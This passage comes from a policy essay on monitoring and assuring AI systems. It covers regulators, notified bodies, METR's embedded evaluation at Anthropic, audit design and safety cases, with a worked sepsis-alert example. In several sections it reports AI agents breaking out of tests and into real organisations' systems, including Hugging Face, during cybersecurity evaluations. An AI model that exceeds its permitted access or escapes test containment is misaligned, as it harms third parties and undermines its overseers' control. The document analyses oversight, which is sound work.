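| Notified body | The technical file and site visits | Good on products, less tested on AI | Partial, since the provider picks and pays it | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Shared registry | Results from many sites | Good at statistics | Fairly good | None |
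| Sector regulator | What the law lets it demand | Knows the hazards, often short of AI specialists | Good | Strong, through permits and recalls |
| National AI institute | By agreement with developers | High | Good, but needs their cooperation | Usually none |
| General AI authority | What the law lets it demand | New and still building up | Good | Strong on paper |

The developer lacks only independence, but that is what an outsider most needs from a monitor. Deployers have the outcome data, but many don't use it. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that 65% of the hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. A registry can spot a shared fault sooner by pooling deployers'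 outcome data, but it can't make anyone withdraw the product.

### Who does what in the European Union

The AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including hiring, education and border control. In seven of them, the provider assesses its own system before sale, so no outsider has to check, for example, a program that ranks job applicants. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or similar official specifications. Most of the standards don't exist yet, so providers of biometric systems may well need an outside assessor, called a notified body, when the rules start to apply in December 2027.

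AI in regulated products goes through the assessment required by the law covering that product. A notified body for medical devices, which the provider chooses and pays, assesses the sepsis alert. The notified body audits the provider at least once a year and must visit unannounced at least once every five years.

Those unannounced visits were a response to a scandal over PIP, a French maker of breast implants that secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. Even under the newer rules, the visits are too far apart to replace monthly monitoring.

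After sale, each country's market surveillance authorities take over supervision. For the alert, this would normally be the authority that already supervises medical devices. It can demand the technical documentation and the training and test data, ask for the source code if those are not enough, and order the provider to correct or withdraw the product. But it doesn't receive the alert's monthly results, so it depends heavily on complaints and incident reports.

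The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as one that summarises nurses' notes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, testing models, restricting their sale and seeking fines.

### The United States, Britain and South Korea

The United States has no general AI authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has the expertise to test advanced models, mainly for risks to national security, but it works through voluntary agreements with developers. Sector regulators have more power, but only over products in their sector. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require medical device manufacturers to report deaths and can order recalls, but Epic's first sepsis prediction model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

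The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC can demand documents and impose lasting conditions, but it investigates suspected violations and doesn't watch systems from month to month.

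Some state lawmakers want private bodies to monitor AI developers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve "independent verification organisations" to check developers against standards. The bill originally offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. It did not pass that year. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Four months is frequent for an audit, but a developer can release several models in that time. Many employers decided that New York's Local Law 144 did not apply to them, so either kind of law would have to define clearly whom it covers.

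Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement. Its work shows that a government can recruit people able to examine the most capable models, and that a monitoring body can cause harm. In a cybersecurity test, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI itself made the incident public and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

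The UK government plans to build a profession of third-party assurers for the wider market. Its September 2025 roadmap starts with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information companies should share, and adds an £11 million innovation fund. These steps should make assurers more competent, but they would not give them the right to see information that a company wants to withhold.

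South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, lets the science ministry demand documents, inspect companies and order corrections. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, including some medical uses, must manage its risks, but the law only encourages them to obtain outside certification. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size might matter to a small provider of a sepsis alert but would have little effect on a large developer.

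### California takes Waymo off the freeway

A sector regulator can act quickly when a company needs its permission to operate. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit on 11 November to keep it off freeways.

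*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier corrective actions had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo pointed out that the incident on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV still seems right to have acted, because a car that drives among road workers can kill somebody long before the statistics show the danger. Waymo's crash comparison could not have given this warning because it leaves out freeways.

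The ban was also narrow, which made it easier to impose. Waymo could keep driving in the cities, and it voluntarily paused freeway rides in other states. A medical regulator could similarly bar the sepsis alert from the maternity ward and leave it running elsewhere.

The DMV's weakness is its limited access to evidence. Part of the evidence against Waymo was a video that a passing driver had posted online. When the department suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, it accused the company of not showing it the part of a video in which a car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise disputed this. A regulator that relies on a company's own recordings can be misled after a serious incident, when it needs them most.

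### Whether the AI Office can police tests

The AI Office's first big case depends on how far its powers reach. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

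Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations. These could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The legal difficulty is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the break-ins had real victims. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The companies can reply that they never meant to run such a trial, and that Anthropic's models were supposed to be in a simulation.

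The Commission has a good argument, based on Article 55, that the Act applies before a model is released. The article requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources likewise suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covers such research.

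Whether the exemption covers these incidents may depend on timing, since a test of a model already on sale is hard to describe as research before release. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the answer could differ between incidents. If the exemption covers them, the AI Office will have strong powers over models on the market and much weaker ones over the laboratories where these models broke out.

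### METR inside Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closer than most outsiders to monitoring a developer from within. The documents it has checked include Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report is built much like an assurance case. It argues that the risk from misaligned models is low because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

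Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, broadly accepted the report's conclusion but not the evidence for it. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This reassurance is weak because it will no longer apply once models are capable enough to do great harm.

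The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much broader, "employee-like access" for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks.

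METR's better access did not extend to its readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and reveal that the redactions mattered, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. One conclusion, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

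Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties and that it shares an office building with some developers' staff. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank can't remove the supervisors its regulator places there.

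But METR has had some effect even without authority. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that while Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a batch that its own search had missed, and that this batch included a fourth break-in. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

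Cotra (2026), who works on such evaluations, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators can "verify" much yet. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra concludes that evaluators should investigate as scientists do and publish as much evidence as they can, which would also let outsiders tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. This seems a sound test of any private monitor. METR's November assessment meets it only in part, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came closer. The four companies had no right to approve the public text, and METR reported almost no important redactions.

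### Certifying the certifiers

Evaluators also need to be assessed. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the companies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers. It adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 on matters such as what auditors must know about AI and how much time they should allow for an audit. The general rules bar a certifier from advising a client on the system it certifies, and require at least yearly visits during a certificate's usual three-year life.

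These rules deal with incompetence and one conflict of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. Because ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, a certifier could also satisfy all of these rules without employing anyone who knows how to count missed sepsis cases.

American lawmakers face the same choice for evaluators of advanced models. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of certain disasters. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

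Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A register would only identify evaluators to the department, whereas a licence would let it turn away incompetent ones and remove those that go easy on their clients. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds Anthropic's bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the bill, and its head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said the draft did not include everything the company would like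 to see in law.

There is a decent argument against licensing evaluators now. A licensing body needs to know what a competent evaluation looks like, and if Cotra is right, nobody can yet specify that. Strict entry rules might also exclude capable newcomers and protect a few large audit firms. However, the government could license evaluators on independence now, since checking who owns shares in a developer requires no scientific advances. The ban on payment by results is not enough, because a developer that dislikes an honest report can hire a different evaluator the next year.

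### The Gujarat pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 it had required many plants to commission a yearly audit from a private auditor, which the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

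About half of the plants, chosen by lot, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, a step known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

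Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where real measurements would not cluster. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from having better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The heaviest polluters cut it most, and they had the most to fear because the regulator could close a plant and tended to save its penalties for extreme cases.

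The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it can't separate their effects. But back-checks look promising, because if an auditor invents one reading in five, ten random checks have an 89% chance of including at least one invented reading (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Most of this should carry over to the sepsis alert. Hospitals could pay into a fund, which would randomly assign each one an auditor. The auditor would count the confirmed and missed cases, and a second team would recount a sample from the same records. Like two engineers measuring the same chimney, two competent teams using the same definition of sepsis should get nearly the same figure.

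The Gujarat scheme carries over much less well to judging whether an advanced model is misaligned. Two honest evaluators may disagree about that, so a back-check couldn't distinguish a dishonest report from a difference of opinion. Random assignment also needs a large pool of auditors, and only a few organisations can evaluate the most capable models. Developers would object, with some reason, to having the people who see their secrets chosen at random. Paying evaluators from a central fund can deal with auditors protecting their fees, which was the main problem in Gujarat, but not with friendships between evaluators and developers.

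The method would be better suited to narrower tasks at AI developers, where a second evaluator could reread a random sample of the transcripts that the first had cleared, or rerun a published safety test. Paying evaluators centrally would also help, even without a lottery, because a developer could no longer punish a critical evaluator by ending its contract.

### The case for each arrangement

Companies can monitor their own systems quickly and at large scale. After its fourth break-in came to light, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. No outside team could have done this without the company's computers and cooperation. A developer can also fix a fault on the day it finds it, and can monitor without sharing trade secrets or users' conversations. Where customers can easily see failures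 and leave, the developer has good commercial reasons to look for them. Those reasons are weakest for faults that outsiders wouldn't notice, which are the ones they most need monitoring to find.

Supporters of licensed private evaluators argue that skilled people are scarce, and that a private firm can pay them more than a government can, work in several countries and specialise in, say, hospital software. They add that a firm that can lose its licence has a commercial reason to stay credible. Private auditing in Gujarat has produced honest reports, but also almost worthless ones when the client picked the auditor, so the case for private evaluators depends on who assigns and pays them.

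Only a public body can compel a company to give it access. Waymo could not have declined the DMV's order, and Anthropic and OpenAI can't ignore the AI Office's requests as easily as they might ignore a researcher's. Public bodies also answer to elected governments for how much risk they accept, which no private evaluator does. However, a public body can have access and legal power and still fail to use that power effectively, as has happened with the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank concluded that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses there but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

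A mixed arrangement looks best on the evidence so far, because the bodies fail different tests. The fourth break-in is a small example of how they can help each other. The company had the transcripts but found the missing ones only when it had to prepare them for an outsider. A public authority could make access a legal duty and decide which redactions are justified, which METR cannot do.

In a mixed system, each body may assume that another is doing the monitoring. Suppose the sepsis alert slowly gets worse at one hospital. The provider doesn't have the diagnoses it would need to detect this, and the hospital believes that the provider is monitoring its own product. The notified body visited in January, and the authority is waiting for an incident report. Each has done roughly what the law requires, but the alert continues to miss more cases than it used to. The system needs one named body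 that must produce the monthly figure and another that must request it if it doesn't arrive.

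## One assurance system built from these parts

An assurance case can record who produces the sepsis alert's monthly figure, who asks for it if it is late, and why it matters. It links a top claim about the system to sub-claims and the evidence for each. A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is about safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that new defence, nuclear power and rail systems in Britain need one before they can be approved.

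### From a top claim to its doubts

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, builds a small safety case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins first specifies which pump the claim covers, which user's guide defines routine use, and how far engineers must reduce each risk for the pump to count as adequately safe. Hawkins then splits the claim into one sub-claim for each known hazard, namely low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and keeps splitting these until evidence can support each one directly.

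After every split, the developer looks for reasons why the argument might be wrong, which researchers call defeaters. Some are evidence that the claim is false. If the sepsis alert flagged only half of 2,000 new cases, that would rebut the claim that it flags 80%. Other defeaters are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, but they don't show that the claim is false. If clerks had been recording sepsis whenever the alert sounded, the alert might still flag 80% of real cases, but the hospital's records would no longer be good evidence of that.

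Hawkins gives the developer five ways to respond to a doubt: show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, add reasons to trust the evidence, show that staff follow the necessary rules in daily use, or monitor for the problem. In the pump example, the list of hazards left out allergic reactions, which earlier pumps had caused. Hawkins adds this hazard to the list, adds a fourth sub-claim, and gives users a way to report hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

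### The case for the sepsis alert

The hospital's top claim could be that version 4 of the alert is fit for use on its adult wards for the next 12 months. "Fit for use" means all four sub-claims in the table hold, so a good result in one area can't make up for a failure in another.

| | Safety | Transparency | Comprehensibility | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The alert flags at least 80% of patients who develop sepsis, three or more hours before onset | The hospital has correct instructions for the version it runs | Ward nurses can predict the alert and notice wrong scores | For any missed case, named people can explain what happened |
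| Standard | The hospital's own 80%; Article 9 of the AI Act for managing risk | Article 13, with ISO/IEC 12792 as a checklist | The hospital's own pass marks, since Article 14 sets none | Article 12 for logs; ISO/IEC 42001 for roles |
| Verification evidence | It flagged 82% of 2,000 stored cases in time | An assessor checks the instructions against the list and reruns the accuracy test | An engineer changes the readings named in an explanation and checks that the score moves | An auditor picks 20 old scores and reconstructs the readings, version and threshold behind each |
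| Validation evidence | A silent trial, then a staged release | Buyers decide better with the instructions than with a brochure | 80 nurses take the 48-case test | A panel investigates an invented death and gets answers from everyone it questions |
| Monitored measure | Share of confirmed cases flagged in time each month | Days between installing a version and receiving its instructions | Average mark of 20 nurses, chosen by lot, on 12 charts twice a year | Changes with no named approver |
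| Threshold | 69%, then 63% | More than 0 days | Below 75% | One change |
| Response | Below 69%, a doctor reads the missed cases; below 63%, the hospital restores the previous version | The hospital goes back to the old version until the instructions arrive | The hospital retrains nurses or changes the explanation | The hospital or provider reverses the change until someone approves it |
| Responsible body | The hospital produces the figure; a shared registry chases it | The provider; the notified body checks at its yearly audit | The hospital, through its head of nursing | The hospital board for the threshold, the provider for the model |
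| Main doubt | Doctors may overlook the same cases as the alert | Staff may not read the instructions | Nurses may do worse on a busy ward | Someone may delete the logs before a family complains |

The registry can't force a hospital to send the figure, so it would need an agreement to tell the medical device authority when a figure is missing. The table also has only one measure for most areas. A real plan would add others from NIST's six monitoring categories, such as the number of minutes each week when no readings arrive.

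The numbers in the safety column are the firmest, but they depend on somebody having recognised sepsis. A doctor's review of patient records can reduce that doubt but not remove it, so the assurance case should include how many records the doctor read and what they contained.

### Change control

All of this evidence concerns version 4, but the provider will want to release version 5. Change control is the procedure for deciding who may change a system, which tests the change must pass and which earlier evidence still applies.

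In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on much of this with FDA in advance, in an optional change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA staff explained that once the agency has authorised a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it uses the agreed methods and meets the agreed performance criteria. Otherwise the usual rules apply, and a change big enough to belong in such a plan will generally need a new submission.

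For the sepsis alert, the plan might allow the provider to retrain the same type of network every six months, with the same inputs. Each new version would have to flag at least 80% of 2,000 cases that were not used to train it, without raising more false alarms than before. The impact assessment would have to address patients whom early treatment saved from sepsis, since their records can introduce errors when the model is retrained. The plan would not cover extending the alert to children.

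A substandard version is more likely to pass by luck when the test uses fewer cases. Suppose a retrained version really flags only 78% of cases. It would reach the 80% pass mark about once in 60 tests of 2,000 cases, but more than a quarter of the time in tests of 200. If the provider trained four such versions and tested each on 200 fresh cases, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 72%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as set a pass mark.

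Software can enforce part of such a plan. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that turn requirements into machine-readable rules and automatically block updates that violate them. This stops managers from skipping a required test to save time, but people still have to decide which tests are appropriate.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial.

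The two approaches have similar written rules, but they differ in who checks the plan. FDA reviews the manufacturer's methods and pass marks before it authorises them. A notified body could do much the same for the sepsis alert in Europe. But for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses itself, so it also decides whether its own change is substantial. A hospital that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. Using the alert on the children's ward, against the instructions, would probably have this effect.

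A change rarely invalidates all the old evidence. The table covers retraining, a move to another hospital and a new base model. A base model is the general model a product depends on, such as a language model that summarises the nurses' notes.

| Evidence | After retraining | After a new base model | At a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the surrounding code | Still valid | Still valid if the code is the same | Still valid, but an engineer must check the units in the new feed |
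| Proofs about the network | Run them again | Run them again if the model is small enough | Still valid for readings within the stated limits |
| Accuracy on stored cases | Test again on unseen cases | Test again, and check that the model has not trained on them | Still true, but weak until the hospital tests its own records |
| Silent trial | Repeat for a few weeks | Repeat in full | Repeat in full |
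| Nurses' test | Repeat if the explanations change | Repeat | Repeat with local nurses |
| Roles, contracts and logs | Still valid | Add the new supplier | The hospital's part starts again |

The test cases usually last longer than the results. A provider with 2,000 carefully labelled cases can test a new version in an afternoon, whereas collecting and labelling them may have taken a year. (It has to replace them once they have influenced the design.)

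A new base model is the riskiest of the three changes because it can happen without the hospital doing anything. The company that runs a language model may replace it under the same name. The provider's contract with that company should require notice of any replacement and let the provider stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

### Five existing designs

Several groups have published designs for assessing AI systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Carnegie Mellon University for outside assessors. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a Swiss certification scheme that they presented at a 2024 symposium on scaling up AI assessment. Buscemi and colleagues map the duties in the AI Act to ways of checking compliance. Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing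 framework and toolkit, in 2022, and NIST has drafted TEVV-Athlon.

| Design | What it covers | How people have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Processes and results, from the first idea to monitoring | Two systems and six expert interviews |
| Forster and colleagues | 139 objectives, mostly on human oversight, reliability and transparency | Technical methods tried on real use cases |
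| Buscemi and colleagues | 11 groups of AI Act duties for high-risk systems | One case study of a system for cars |
| AI Verify | 11 principles, through process checks and software tests | Company pilots, including one in 2025 that paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms |
| TEVV-Athlon | A method for designing one's own evaluation | One constructed example |

In the Carnegie Mellon framework, an assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people affected by the system, collects documents, data and code, and grades each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The researchers tried it on a program that tagged business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. Their interviews with 11 people brought up problems. A designer of the tagging tool said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed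 it.

The framework is meant to grade results as well as processes, but the researchers didn't collect data on results, such as how well the model performed, in either trial. They also based the grading scheme partly on what they learned in the first trial, so only the second comes close to an independent test. The six experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a proper test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years.

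The Swiss scheme is more specific about methods. Its developers analysed 38 standards, laws and guides and identified 95 technical methods for testing a model. The scheme has 62 objectives for human oversight but only two for safety. Some of the reliability objectives would also be relevant to safety, but a hospital would still need its own hazard analysis. The developers had yet to add data governance, fairness and privacy.

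Buscemi and colleagues label each check as a control (a check on how people work) or a test of the system itself. The distinction is useful, but some of their "tests" only confirm that someone else has tested. For drift, for example, the assessor confirms that the provider has a way to detect it. An assessor could confirm this for the sepsis alert without finding out that the monthly limit is too low to catch anything.

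AI Verify comes with software that can test some kinds of model for fairness, robustness and explainability, so a company can start quickly. Neither AI Verify nor NIST sets a pass mark. Marks reports that in NIST's four-stage draft method, an organisation first states and organises its objectives, then defines and builds the evaluation, applies it and takes measurements, and finally combines and questions the results. Because the objectives come first, a hospital that wants to know whether nurses will act on an alert would be less likely to end up with a benchmark score instead.

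None of these designs has been shown to reduce the number of people harmed by the systems it assesses. Until one has, a hospital could sensibly borrow from several, using NIST's stages to decide what to measure, the Swiss list to find technical methods, the AI Act map to look for missing duties, and the Carnegie Mellon interviews to find out whether its nurses want another alert.

### When the areas conflict

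Detailed logs help with accountability but make patients' privacy harder to protect. The investigator of the death in bed 12 needed a detailed log, but the provider's copy could have omitted the patient's name. The hospital could keep the key that links a log to a patient, and delete the readings after two years unless someone has complained. The hospital decides how long to keep the readings, with advice from its data protection officer, and the data protection authority can overrule it. Buscemi and colleagues treat the GDPR's existing assessments and records as a source of checks for the AI Act, so the hospital may be able to use one set of documents for both laws.

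A simpler model may be easier to understand but miss more patients. Suppose the hospital has 600 sepsis cases a year, and a simple alert flags 80% of them while an opaque one flags 83%. The opaque alert would flag 18 more patients, but nurses might catch more of the simple alert's mistakes. The hospital should therefore compare how many patients get timely treatment when nurses use each alert, and how many get antibiotics they don't need. A committee of doctors, nurses and patients should choose the alert, rather than the provider, which has a product to sell. Before seeing the results, the committee should agree how many unnecessary treatments it would accept for each extra patient treated in time.

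Security can also conflict with careful testing. If an attacker could break into the alert's server, the hospital can't wait two months for a silent trial of the fix. An engineer could instead run both the old and new software on 5,000 stored records. If every score is identical, the named approvers at the provider and the hospital could install the fix the same day. If any score differs, the fix has changed more than security, and the approvers have to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of a worse alert.

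No one may give up a legal requirement in exchange for another goal. For decisions within those limits, the hospital should record in the assurance case who made each one and why, because the overruled position is usually a doubt that may turn out to be right.

### The Nimrod inquiry

The most serious objection to assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may not look very hard for evidence that it isn't. The standard example is Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, after refuelling in the air, it caught fire over Afghanistan because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

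The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", according to the inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, explains how this happened. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The crews and engineers at its base took no part, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks were still not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

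Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and states that researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. AI developers who write safety cases for their own models have the same problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building such a case as motivated reasoning, in which the developer may be trying to demonstrate safety rather than find out whether the model is safe.

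The Nimrod accident shows that the bias can contribute to deaths, but one accident can't show how often this happens, or whether another method would have found the fault. Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, also wrote that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so comparing it with a safer industry doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases.

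Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter and have the people who operate and maintain the equipment help to write them. For the sepsis alert, that means involving night nurses. Independent reviewers can still challenge the case once it is written. Hawkins recommends that developers look for doubts at every step and that reviewers who had no part in the work look for the ones they missed.

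*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that developers document their search for doubts as an essential part of the case. It also describes a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. The hospital could ask two doctors to argue that the alert makes care worse. They might suspect that nurses check patients less often when the alert is silent. The hospital would then have a reason to measure how long those patients wait for treatment.

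Recording doubts can also become a ritual. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for doubts can suffer from confirmation bias too. A developer could list 50 trivial doubts, answer them all and look thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each doubt, how severe and likely it is, and why anyone dismissed it, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. A card for the sepsis alert might state that the silent trial ran in June and July, and that flu patients with fevers and fast pulses could cause many more false alarms in January. That doubt is severe, and the hospital can test it on last winter's records.

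The Nimrod case also suggests that writing down a problem isn't enough, since people gave approval with so many risks unresolved. Unresolved doubt about a risk that could kill people should block approval unless a named person accepts that risk in writing.

The reply to the charge of confirmation bias is plausible, but little evidence supports it. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether safety cases are worth their cost, and they consider confirmation bias a credible objection. The closest experiment may be the one with Gujarat's pollution auditors, but it introduced back-checks alongside several other changes. Researchers could test the reply directly by planting ten faults in a copy of the sepsis case and comparing how many of the faults reviewers find with and without a countercase.

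### Cost and proportionate tiers

An assurance case takes money and time from other safety work. For the sepsis alert, a doctor might spend 200 hours a year reading records, 80 nurses might spend 90 minutes each on the comprehension test, and an analyst might need a day a week to maintain the case. That adds up to about 700 hours a year, or two-fifths of a full-time job. This is about two minutes for each of the hospital's 20,000 annual admissions.

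A hospital a tenth of the size would need almost as many hours to maintain its assurance case, and would learn much less from five sepsis cases a month. It should share the work by joining a registry and reusing the provider's evidence wherever that evidence covers similar patients.

Most programs need far less assurance than the sepsis alert. A useful rule is to base the effort on how much harm a failure could do and how likely someone is to notice it in time. A program that plans the canteen menu might need only a named owner, an address for complaints and a check on allergies. If a language model summarises notes that nurses can still read in full, the hospital could test it on 300 notes and check a new sample every three months. The sepsis alert needs everything in the table. A program that started antibiotics by itself would also need a randomised trial and an assessor whom the provider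 neither chose nor paid.

Someone other than the provider should confirm the tier, because a lower tier saves the provider money. In the Swiss scheme, the applicant proposes a risk level and the certifier checks it. New York's hiring law left the equivalent decision to employers, with poor results.

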